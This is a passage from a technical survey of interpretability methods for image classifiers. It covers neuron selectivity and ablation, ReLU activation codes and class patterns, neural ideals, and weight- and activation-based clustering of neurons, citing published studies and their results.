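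When they ranked all the neurons of an MNIST network together, the results broadly agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more damage than removing random ones. But when they ranked each layer separately, the pattern reversed in most of the ReLU networks, and removing the most informative or selective neurons generally did the most damage.

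This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each of several groups reverses in the pooled data. For example, three first-layer neurons might have selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and removing each one might lower accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points respectively. Three second-layer neurons might have selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with drops of 1, 2 and 3 points. Within each layer, the more selective neurons matter more. Across all six, the rank correlation is −0.54, because later layers tend to be more selective and less sensitive to ablation.

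The paradox cannot explain everything in the 2018 results, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer of their CIFAR-10 network. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Batch normalization may account for some of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks that used it.

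The cumulative removals also show that a group of neurons can be sufficient for classification without being necessary. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, and removing all the others made almost no difference, so the 70 were both necessary and sufficient. In the fourth layer, 100 of the 500 neurons were sufficient for full accuracy, but about 250 had to be removed to disable the network. Calling the 100 "the neurons that do the classifying" would wrongly suggest that the network could not do without them.

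Amjad and colleagues also describe a case that no ranking of single neurons can account for, in which an image belongs to a class exactly when one of two neurons is on and the other is off. If all four on-off combinations are equally common, each neuron is on for half of the images in the class and half of the others. Each neuron therefore has zero selectivity, even though the two together determine the class.

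### Networks trained to be less selective

Even a perfect ablation experiment on a finished network cannot reveal whether the network needed selective neurons in the first place. Training adjusted all the other weights on the assumption that the neuron would be there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

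loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Selectivity is averaged within each convolutional layer and then across layers. A negative α adds selectivity to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive α has the opposite effect. The output layer is exempt because it has to be selective for the network to classify anything. The table gives the results for three convolutional networks. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

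| Network | Data | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About 2% lower |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About 1% lower |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | 2 points higher (51.6% to 53.6%) |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No clear change |

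Increasing class selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the weakest setting, and eventually reduced it to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy fell more sharply. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in individual neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to classify well.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had merely shifted selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. They searched for the most selective weighted combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. There, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before, so the layers closest to the output may still have separated the classes in much the same way, without relying on single neurons that are each selective for a class.

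They conclude that a network can learn to classify CIFAR-10 with hardly any selective neurons, whereas ablation tests whether a trained network needs the ones it has. An ordinary network with a selective truck neuron may still depend on it, and an explanation of that network has to describe the solution it learned, not the alternatives it could have learned.

### Selective neurons early in training

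Networks develop class-selective neurons, which is odd if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in a ResNet-50, which has four successive blocks of layers, as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks during the first epoch, or pass through the training images. Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

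They then applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the first three blocks. The network ended up clearly less accurate when the penalty was present from the start of training, but almost as accurate as one without a penalty when it began after one to five epochs. So selectivity seems to help mainly in the first epoch. A mild penalty did little harm even from the start, which fits the earlier results on CIFAR-10. Encouraging extra selectivity early on brought no benefit. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the selective neurons in the earlier blocks of a trained network are left over from a crude early strategy for telling classes apart.

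Their ablations support part of this account. Removing the most selective channels first did more damage early in training than later, at least in two of the first three blocks. But in all of the first three blocks, removing channels in random order did even more damage at every stage of training. In the last block, removing the selective channels did more damage than removing random ones throughout training. These within-block comparisons also show that the layer-by-layer pattern in Amjad and colleagues' small networks does not hold in every network. All of this evidence comes from ImageNet, so it is uncertain whether selective neurons are equally important in the first epoch on CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

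### Large weights

If selectivity is a poor guide to importance, weight size might be a better one. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which is one connection between two units.

They ranked the weights by absolute size and, separately, by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. On CIFAR-10, the top 10% of the two rankings shared slightly more than 25% of their weights. That is a weak match, although two unrelated rankings would share only about 10%. The ranking by accuracy is also noisy, because removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy.

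Changing many large weights together had a much bigger effect. Adding the same small constant to the largest tenth of the weights in a CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. Chen and colleagues also set groups of weights to zero, held them there, and retrained the rest of the network. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the largest. When the researchers divided the largest tenth more finely, the lasting damage in the two ResNets was concentrated around the top 0.1% of weights.

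So a few very large weights may be hard to replace, but a weight's size alone does not show that it is important. The study did not measure selectivity, and its results do not transfer directly to whole neurons. For whole neurons, Zhou and colleagues found that only one of their measures, the sum of the absolute values of a channel's weights, predicted the damage to overall accuracy. It also predicted the damage to individual classes.

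### Which claims survive

How much a network depends on its class-selective neurons varies between networks and layers. The most selective neurons were not the most important ones in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of 2018, or in much of ResNet-50. But selective neurons are not generally irrelevant or harmful, since single channels can matter a great deal to particular classes, and in the last block of ResNet-50 the selective channels mattered more than random ones. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate neurons, especially near the output, but each candidate still needs a causal test.

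Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a demanding test in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. If a network relies on individual selective neurons, removing one should reduce accuracy on images that contain its preferred feature, and the reduction should be larger for more selective neurons. If the network relies instead on combinations of neurons, removing an equally meaningful combination should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

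Testing a supposed truck neuron in a CIFAR-10 network means removing it and reporting the drop in accuracy on trucks and on each of the other nine classes, alongside the drops from removing random neurons in the same layer. The test is worth repeating with the neuron's activation replaced by zero and by its average, because neuron B passed one version and failed the other. If accuracy on trucks stays the same, another neuron may serve the same function, and only removing both together would reveal this.

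## Groups defined by which neurons fire for a class

Removing neurons one at a time can miss what several of them do together, as with the redundant pairs in MNIST networks. A simple way to find a group is to record which neurons fire for each image and look for combinations shared by images of the same class. This takes little computation, so researchers can apply it to whole layers or networks.

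### From an image to a code

An image's activation pattern has a 1 for each hidden neuron whose activation is above zero when the network processes the image, and a 0 for every other hidden neuron. In the four-neuron digit reader, neurons A, B, C and D have activations of 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0 for the example 3, so its pattern is 1110. A typical 2 activates only B and D, so its pattern is 0101. Many papers call such a string a code.

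The cut-off at zero ignores how large the activations are, but it is less arbitrary than counting the top 5% of images as active, because the ReLU also cuts off at zero. Once the on-off states are fixed, the network only multiplies and adds, so it applies the same linear formula, plus a constant, to all images with the same code (*REALM*, 2026). For the code 1110, the digit reader's score for "3" is 0.5×A + 2.0×B + 1.0×C, where each activation is a weighted sum of pixels plus a bias.

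In *ReLU Code Space*, Shepeleva, Zellinger and colleagues (2020) prove that all possible inputs with the same code form one region with flat sides. They compare codes by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. For example, the distance between 1110 and 0101 is 3.

A code determines which formula the network applies, but not the result. Suppose an odd-looking image gives A, B and C activations of 2.0, 0.1 and 1.0, and leaves D off. Its code is 1110, the same as the example 3's, but it scores 2.2 for "3" and 2.4 for "5", so the network predicts "5".

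### Ten clusters in 1,000 neurons

In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST and recorded which of the 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer were on for each of the 10,000 test images. They mapped these patterns with t-SNE, which places similar items close together in two dimensions. The map had ten distinct clusters, one for each digit. Some 4s lay among the 9s, where the network had mistaken one digit for the other.

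The same layer of an untrained network showed no clusters, so training must have produced them. But the first hidden layer of an untrained network did show some structure, because images of the same digit have ink in similar places and even random weights preserve some of that similarity. Clusters in an early layer are therefore weaker evidence that the network has learned something about the classes.

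Srivastava and colleagues used nearest-neighbour classification to measure how much the patterns reveal about an image's class. This method gives each test image the most common label among the training images with the most similar patterns. The table compares its error rate with the network's. A maxout network divides neurons into small groups and passes only the largest value in each group to the next layer, so the pattern records which neuron in each group had the largest value.

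| Data | Network | Network's error rate | Error rate using patterns alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 1.61% | 1.58% |
| MNIST | Maxout | 1.16% | 1.31% |
| MNIST | Convolutional maxout | 0.52% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maxout | 9.94% | 11.36% |

Nearest-neighbour classification with the full activations had an error rate of 9.63% on CIFAR-10, so discarding the activations' sizes raised the error by less than two percentage points. The on-off states contain most of the information needed to classify the images. But the network itself uses the sizes, and it does not classify images by looking up similar training images. The result also does not identify a "3 group", because the comparison uses all the neurons in the layer.

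He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, got similar results with five convolutional networks on MNIST, where nearest-neighbour classification on codes was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate. They also sorted the codes into ten clusters without using the labels, then matched the clusters to digits. The matching was very accurate for four of the five networks, but only about 70% accurate for the fifth and for wide fully connected networks. So codes can contain enough information to classify digits even when they do not fall neatly into one cluster per digit.

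Codes also change during training. Srivastava and colleagues found that early in training, the average neuron switched state on up to 20% of the images from one pass through the training set to the next, but this soon fell below 5%. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026), a network with 16 hidden neurons learned to tell 3s from 5s, and the codes of some images kept changing late in training. A group that depends on exact codes may therefore change if training continues a little longer.

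### Neurons that must be on or off

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines a group by what the codes of a class have in common. Its neural activation pattern, or class pattern for short, specifies which neurons must be on and which must be off. The remaining neurons can be in either state. An image follows the pattern if it puts every specified neuron in its required state.

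The algorithm for finding a class pattern has one setting, the agreement level δ, which should be above 0.5:

1. Run all the training images of the class through the network and record which neurons are on.
2. For each neuron, calculate the fraction of these images on which it is on.
3. If the fraction is at least δ, add the neuron to the "on" set. If it is at most 1 − δ, add it to the "off" set. Otherwise, leave it out.

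Suppose five images of a 3 have the codes 1101, 1101, 1100, 1101 and 1001.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which it is on | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Requirement at full agreement | on | either | off | either |
| Requirement at 80% agreement | on | on | off | on |

At 80% agreement, only three of the five images follow the whole pattern, because neuron 4 is off in the third image and neuron 2 is off in the fifth. The algorithm checks agreement separately for each neuron, so different neurons can have different images as exceptions. If 100 neurons each agree on 99% of the images and their exceptions are independent, only about 37% of the images would follow the whole pattern. Geng and colleagues define a class pattern as one that at least a fraction δ of the images follow in full, and they describe the algorithm as an approximation.

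The patterns are not just accidents of the training images, since they also held for most new images in tests on fully connected MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer. At full agreement, 9,749 of the 10,000 test images followed the pattern of their own digit. There were only 208 cases of an image following another digit's pattern, and some of those images looked mislabelled.

But most of the neurons in a pattern are not specific to its digit. At full agreement, each digit's pattern shares between 93% and 98% of its neurons with the pattern of some other digit. For the digit 3, only about 3% of the neurons in the pattern are missing from the pattern it overlaps with most. Geng and colleagues could also construct inputs that follow the patterns of any two digits at once, so no two patterns can require the same neuron to be in opposite states.

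Some of the shared neurons may be off on nearly every image. Geng and colleagues also trained a six-neuron network to classify 20 points, and one of its neurons was off on all 20, so it belongs to the patterns of both classes. If an analyst called every neuron in the pattern for the digit 3 "the 3 neurons", the group would include many such neurons. The analyst can remove them by computing the pattern for all digits together and leaving out the neurons it contains.

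On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues found no class pattern at full agreement in a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, so they had to allow exceptions. Lowering the agreement level makes a pattern stricter. For some of these stricter patterns, a verification program can prove that every possible image that follows the pattern gets the same label.

### Allowed and forbidden codes

A class pattern sets a separate requirement for each neuron, so it cannot express a rule such as "neuron 2 or neuron 4 must be on", but polynomials can. Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012) developed this use of polynomials in *The neural ring* for neuroscience, where a neuron might fire only when an animal is in a particular place. Let x₁ be 1 when neuron 1 is on and 0 when it is off, and likewise for the other neurons. If x₁(1 − x₂) is zero for every observed code, neuron 1 never fires without neuron 2, so the places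 where neuron 1 fires lie within those where neuron 2 fires.

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* applies this method to classifiers. The codes of a class's training images are its allowed codes, and all other codes are forbidden. Each forbidden code gets a polynomial with a factor x for every neuron that is on and a factor 1 − x for every neuron that is off. For 1000, this is x₁(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄), which equals 1 on that code and 0 on all others. Together, the polynomials of the forbidden codes are all zero on the allowed codes and nowhere else. The neural ideal of the class is the set of all polynomials that one can build from them by adding them together and multiplying them by other polynomials. (The arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.)

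The five 3s have three allowed codes, 1101, 1100 and 1001, which leaves 13 forbidden ones. Three short polynomials are enough to generate the whole ideal:

1 − x₁, x₃ and (1 − x₂)(1 − x₄)

The first two require neuron 1 to be on and neuron 3 to be off, as does the class pattern at full agreement. The third adds that neurons 2 and 4 are never both off. Five images are too few to show whether this is true of 3s in general.

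The paper's worked example is XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden neurons. Neuron x₃ is on if at least one input is on, and x₄ is on only if both are.

| Inputs | Class | Code (x₁x₂x₃x₄) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0000 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1010 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0110 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1111 |

Class 1 has two allowed codes and 14 forbidden ones. Its ideal is generated by the polynomials 1 − x₁ − x₂, x₁x₂, 1 − x₃ and x₄, which are all zero only when exactly one input is on, x₃ is on and x₄ is off. The paper calls this a complete algebraic description of how the network classifies XOR. But the first two polynomials would be the same for any network that solves XOR, because they only restate the task. The other two give the states of the hidden neurons but don't show how those neurons affect the output.

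The paper also applies the method to an MNIST network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons. It observes that images of the same digit tend to have similar codes, but gives no number for this and does not list the polynomials for any digit. To interpret a hidden neuron, the paper averages the training images that activate it and subtracts the average of those that don't. The resulting picture shows where ink makes the neuron more or less likely to be on.

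It reports no accuracy for the network, no test on held-out images, no ablations and no controls, such as an untrained network. The MNIST example therefore shows how one might apply the method, but not whether the resulting account is faithful.

### Do codes determine the class?

According to the paper's main theorem, the network assigns an image to a class if and only if every polynomial in that class's ideal is zero on the image's code. For example, the network predicts "3" exactly when the code is allowed for 3. This equivalence can fail in two ways.

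One problem is that images of different classes can have the same code. When an image's code makes all the polynomials for class *y* zero but the network assigns the image to another class, the proof treats the code as not allowed for *y*. This step is valid only if no two classes share a code, which the theorem does not state as a condition. In the digit reader, the example 3 and the odd-looking image have the same code but get different predictions.

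*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) gives another counterexample, a version of XOR whose inputs *x* and *y* can take any value. Wherever both hidden neurons are on, the output is 1 − *x* − *y*, and its sign determines the class. At (1, 1) the output is −1, and at (0.25, 0.25) it is 0.5, so two points with the same code belong to different classes.

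The theorem avoids this problem in the paper's XOR example because the code includes the inputs, so two different inputs, and therefore two classes, can never share a code. But this makes the theorem trivial, because anyone who knows the whole input can already work out the network's answer. For larger networks, the paper suggests starting the code at the first hidden layer, in which case two classes could share a code.

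The other problem is unseen codes, because the paper collects the allowed codes from training images only. Its MNIST network has 80 hidden neurons, so 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, codes are possible. Each digit has about 6,000 training images and therefore at most about 6,000 allowed codes. A new 3 could easily have a code that none of the training 3s had. The network might still classify it correctly, although its code is forbidden for 3.

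The huge number of possible codes does not prove that this happens often, because a network can produce only some of them. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) counted the regions along straight lines through the input space of an MNIST network with 96 hidden neurons. A line crossed about 96 regions on average, far fewer than the theoretical maximum.

More direct evidence comes from how often real images share a code. Sattelberg and colleagues found that less than 1% of MNIST images shared a code in simple networks, and the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes several studies with similar results. If almost every training image has its own code, a new image from the same source probably will too. Training isn't needed to produce such codes, since He and colleagues found that almost every MNIST image had its own code even in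 untrained networks.

Codes repeat more often when they cover only a late layer. In CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons, He et al. found that nearly every image had its own first-layer code, while codes in later layers repeated more and were better for classification. The 64-neuron first layer in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* therefore probably makes the codes much more specific to individual images. The second layer has 16 neurons, so it allows only 65,536 codes on its own.

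Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, measured how often held-out images produce unseen codes. They took codes from the 40-neuron last hidden layer of an MNIST network and stored those of the correctly classified training images of each digit. They then checked whether each validation image's code was among those stored for the digit the network predicted. They also tried accepting codes within a Hamming distance of 1 or 2 of a stored code.

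| Codes accepted | Images with an unaccepted code | Of these, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Stored codes only | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Up to 1 neuron different | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Up to 2 neurons different | 0.60% | 31.66% |

When only the stored codes were accepted, 7.66% of the images had a code that was forbidden for the digit the network assigned, yet the network classified about 89% of these images correctly. So a forbidden code does not rule out a class, even in a late layer where codes repeat often. It is still a useful warning, because the network misclassified about 11% of these images, compared with 1.19% of all validation images. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) likewise treats an unseen code as a sign of too little training data or an unfamiliar input, not as evidence for another class.

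According to a second theorem in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, the ideal for a class stops changing once one has included enough training images, whichever images one chooses. The ideal does eventually stop changing if one adds the images in a fixed order, because each image can only add allowed codes and the number of codes is finite. But a different selection of the same size can give a different ideal. Among the five 3s, the first, third and fifth images include all three allowed codes, while the first, second and fourth have only 1101. Only one image has the code 1100 and only one has 1001, so no number smaller than five works for every selection. The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of unseen codes, because even an ideal that includes all the training images can omit the code of the next test image.

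The theorem is also about the network's predictions, whereas the algorithm for collecting allowed codes uses the correct labels. If the network mistakes a 5 in the training set for a 3, the algorithm adds that image's code to the allowed codes for 5. Using the predicted labels instead would fix this, but not the problems of shared and unseen codes.

### Firing together and being used

A class pattern can accurately describe which neurons are on or off for a class, and Geng and colleagues showed that such descriptions can hold for new images. But the pattern supports no causal claim, because the evidence comes from recording activations, not changing them.

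Suppose the pattern for 3 in the digit reader requires A, B and C to be on and D to be off. All four neurons have the same status in the pattern, but removing B changes the prediction for the example 3 and removing A does not. Removing C reduces the prediction's lead without changing the prediction.

Setting D to zero has no effect, because D is already at zero. Setting it to 1.0, its activation on a typical 2, ties the scores for "2" and "3" at 3.0, so the prediction of "3" depends partly on D staying off. Testing a whole class pattern requires both switching off the neurons that should be on and giving the neurons that should be off the activations they have on other digits, with random neurons from the same layer as a control.

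## Groups found by clustering weights or activations

Clustering groups neurons that have strong connections or related activations, and the analyst then checks whether the groups are related to the classes. Because the grouping uses no labels, a close match with the classes would be informative. A class pattern, by contrast, collects the neurons that are in the same state across images of a digit, so a group selected for its activity on 3s is bound to look like a 3 group.

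### From network to graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges, which can have different strengths. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a network into a graph by making each neuron a node and joining neurons in adjacent layers with edges whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values in the small grid of weights that links two channels. The graph leaves out the biases.

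In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues also build graphs from activations. They use the values before the ReLU because the size of a negative value may also carry information. The strength of the edge between two neurons is the square of Spearman's rank correlation between their values over a set of validation images. An edge can join any two neurons, including two in the same layer.

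Both methods discard signs. In the digit reader, neuron B has a weight of 1.0 into "2" and −1.0 into "5", so its edges to both are equally strong, even though it supports "2" and counts against "5". Similarly, correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 both give an edge of 0.64, so two neurons that are almost never active together can end up in the same group.

### The normalized cut

Suppose neurons E and F in one layer connect to neurons G and H in the next.

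| | Weight into G | Weight into H |
|---|---|---|
| E | 4 | 1 |
| F | −1 | 4 |

The obvious division is E with G and F with H, since it cuts only the two weak edges. The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how good a division is:

n-cut = sum over all groups of (strength of edges leaving the group) / (total edge strength of the group's neurons)

Each neuron has a total edge strength of 4 + 1 = 5, so each group's total is 10. The edges leaving each group have a combined strength of 2, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Pairing E with H and F with G gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. Dividing by each group's total raises the n-cut of lopsided divisions, so splitting off E alone gives 5/5 + 5/15, or 1.33.

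Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the probability of leaving a group if one picks a group at random and then follows one of its neurons' edges, choosing strong edges more often. With an n-cut of 0.4 and two groups, that probability is 0.4 / 2 = 20%.

A network with hundreds of neurons has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one approximately, using linear algebra. Let *A* be the table of edge strengths between all pairs of neurons, and *D* a table with each neuron's total strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm solves

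(D − A)u = λDu

Each solution *u* assigns one number to every neuron, and when λ is small, strongly connected neurons get similar numbers. In the example, the solution with the smallest λ, 0, gives all four neurons the same number. The solution with the next smallest, 0.4, gives E and G the number 1 and F and H the number −1, which matches the division found above. To get *k* groups, the algorithm takes the *k* solutions with the smallest λ, treats each neuron's *k* numbers as coordinates, and groups neurons that lie close together.

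### Shuffling the weights

Spectral clustering always returns groups, and a network with a few large weights and many small ones will usually have a fairly low n-cut wherever the large weights are. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network, and compare the n-cuts. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

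The four-neuron example would fail this test. Ignoring signs, there are six ways to arrange two 4s and two 1s in the table. The lowest possible n-cut is 0.4 for two of them and 1.10 for the other four, so one shuffle in three is as clusterable as the original.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* applied the test to its fully connected networks after pruning, with four groups, 320 shuffles per network and ten networks in each condition.

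| Data | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

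Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Dropout made the networks much more clusterable, which was unexpected. It should encourage neurons to spread their weights over many inputs, since any one input may be silent, and that ought to blur the boundaries between groups.

Even the networks that passed were far from being made of separate parts. With four groups, an n-cut of 2.0 means about half the edge strength leaves the group it starts from. The paper calls the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

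The result also depends on the number of groups. When Filan and colleagues divided each of the same MNIST networks into two groups of neurons, none of the ten beat all of its shuffles, with or without dropout, but all of them did when divided into seven.

### What makes a network clusterable

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing, and none became more clusterable than all of its shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, all ten networks memorized the labels, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Learning therefore seems to produce clusterability even when the network only memorizes noise, so a clusterable network's groups need not correspond to anything meaningful in its images.

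Results were more encouraging on a task with two natural parts. The researchers put two MNIST digits side by side in one image and used the last digit of their sum as the label. A network can read the two halves separately and combine the results at the end. All five pruned networks trained on this task beat all 50 of their shuffles, compared with three of five when both halves always showed the same digit and the label was that digit. But networks trained on a mixture of digit images and vertical-line images had n-cuts between those of networks trained on each kind alone, which is evidence against the idea that networks use separate groups of neurons for separate kinds of image.

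The results for convolutional networks are mixed. Using 12 groups and 50 shuffles, Filan and colleagues found that none of their small convolutional MNIST networks passed after pruning. For CIFAR-10 they used VGG networks, which classify about 90% of the test images correctly. After pruning, all five VGGs trained with dropout beat every shuffle, with an average n-cut of 6.3 against 8.0. None of the five trained without dropout or any other regularization (measures against overfitting) did. Without pruning, hardly any VGG passed. Because the outcome changed with the training recipe, the dataset alone does not explain the early failure on CIFAR-10.

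Six well-known ImageNet classifiers were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but some of the margins were tiny. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, and its shuffles averaged 4.185. A shuffle test can show that this 1.4% difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference that small hardly makes the groups more separate.

### Training for clusterability

Networks that do not divide neatly on their own can be trained to. A small λ means a graph is easy to divide, so Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth smallest λ to the loss. They tested this on a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using MNIST images shrunk to 7×7 pixels. After pruning, the average n-cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all of their shuffled versions rose from four to seven out of ten. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%,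 more than the "little" loss the paper describes. Without pruning, accuracy held up, but only one of the ten networks passed the shuffle test.

The other method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. In fully connected MNIST networks, this lowered the n-cut after pruning from 8.9 to 5.8 with almost no change in accuracy. It had much less effect on convolutional networks, and the CIFAR-10 VGGs still failed the shuffle test.

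The tags are random and exist before training, so a clean division in the trained network may largely reproduce them. The n-cut does not measure whether training gives each group its own function.

### Clusters against random groups

Hod and colleagues tested whether clusters differ in function from random groups of neurons. They trained five fully connected networks and five small convolutional networks on MNIST, and five VGGs on CIFAR-10, then divided each network into 16 clusters. They formed the clusters in four ways, using either weights or activations and clustering either the whole network or one layer at a time. Because layers represent different things, they split any cluster that spanned several layers and analysed each layer's part separately. They then compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

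They used four measures. The first is importance, the drop in test accuracy after removing the group by setting all weights into and out of it to zero. The second is class range, the largest drop for any class minus the smallest, which should be high for a group specific to 3s. If the largest drop is 30 points, on 3s, and the smallest is zero, on 8s, the range is 30. If accuracy drops 10 points on every digit, the range is zero.

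The other two measures use an artificial image. An optimizer starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to maximize the sum of the absolute values of the group's pre-ReLU activations. The visualization score is the resulting sum, which is high if one image can drive all the neurons strongly. The researchers then feed this image to the network and calculate the entropy of the output probabilities, which is low if the network confidently assigns the image to a single class.

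Each group is ranked against its 19 random counterparts, and the rank is converted to a number *p*, from 0.025 for first place to 0.975 for last. A network's Fisher statistic is the average of −ln *p* over its groups. This average would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups.

The logarithm gives a lot of weight to clusters that rank first. If half of a network's clusters ranked first and the other half last, the statistic would be (3.69 + 0.03) / 2 = 1.86, even though the clusters would be no better than random groups on average. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, the average of 2x / (x + μ), where *x* is the cluster's value and μ is the average of its random counterparts. It equals 1 when the two are the same and 1.33 when the cluster's value is twice as high.

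With four measures, four clustering methods and several kinds of network, some results would look significant by chance. Hod and colleagues combined the *p*-values of the five networks in each condition and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at 5%. Results counted as significant if their *p*-value was 0.025 or less. The table gives the average Fisher statistics and marks those significantly above 0.98 with an asterisk.

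| Network | Clusters based on | Importance | Class range | Visualization score | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Weights, whole network | 2.13* | 0.91 | 1.32* | 0.92 |
| | Weights, by layer | 2.05* | 0.91 | 1.21* | 1.23* |
| | Activations, whole network | 1.46* | 1.00 | 1.34* | 1.15* |
| | Activations, by layer | 1.69* | 1.03 | 1.36* | 1.12* |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Weights, whole network | 1.29* | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
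| | Weights, by layer | 1.10 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| | Activations, whole network | 1.73* | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| | Activations, by layer | 1.46* | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights, whole network | 1.50* | 2.12* | 1.46* | 0.99 |
| | Weights, by layer | 1.15* | 1.27* | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| | Activations, whole network | 1.40* | 0.97 | 2.34* | 1.08 |
| | Activations, by layer | 1.56* | 1.03 | 2.67* | 1.12* |

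Nearly every method found a larger number of highly important groups than chance would produce. In the CIFAR-10 networks, however, the average cluster mattered somewhat less than a random group, with all four effect measures for importance below 1, even though a few clusters mattered more than any of their random counterparts.

The class ranges are the most relevant result for finding a "3 group" or a "truck group". On MNIST, clusters were never significantly more class-specific than random groups. The effect measures were between 0.53 and 0.70, so the clusters' damage was usually spread more evenly across the digits than that of random groups. In the fully connected networks, this was true even of the weight-based clusters, which on average did at least as much damage as random groups. Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters are coherent with respect to input features, as the visualization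 scores suggest, but not class labels.

The small convolutional networks had no significant visualization scores, so their clusters were not demonstrably coherent in either sense. The weight-based clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks did have significant class ranges, but their effect measures were only 0.41 and 0.69. The significance must therefore come from a minority of very class-specific groups, while many others were less class-specific than random groups. Those few groups might be worth examining individually.

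A version of the two-digit task illustrates how a group of neurons can be coherent without belonging to a class. Hod and colleagues clustered the first layer of networks trained to add two half-width digits, then visualized the pixels each cluster was sensitive to. Almost every cluster responded mainly to the left half or mainly to the right half, and random groups did so much less. Scoring a cluster against the ten possible labels would not reveal that it responds to the left digit.

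### Redundant neurons

A cluster may have a high visualization score simply because its neurons are near copies of each other. Clustering will put such neurons together, and any image that drives one will drive the rest. For clusters based on activations, the score is also partly circular, because the method selects neurons whose values rise and fall together or in opposition, and the score counts large values of either sign.

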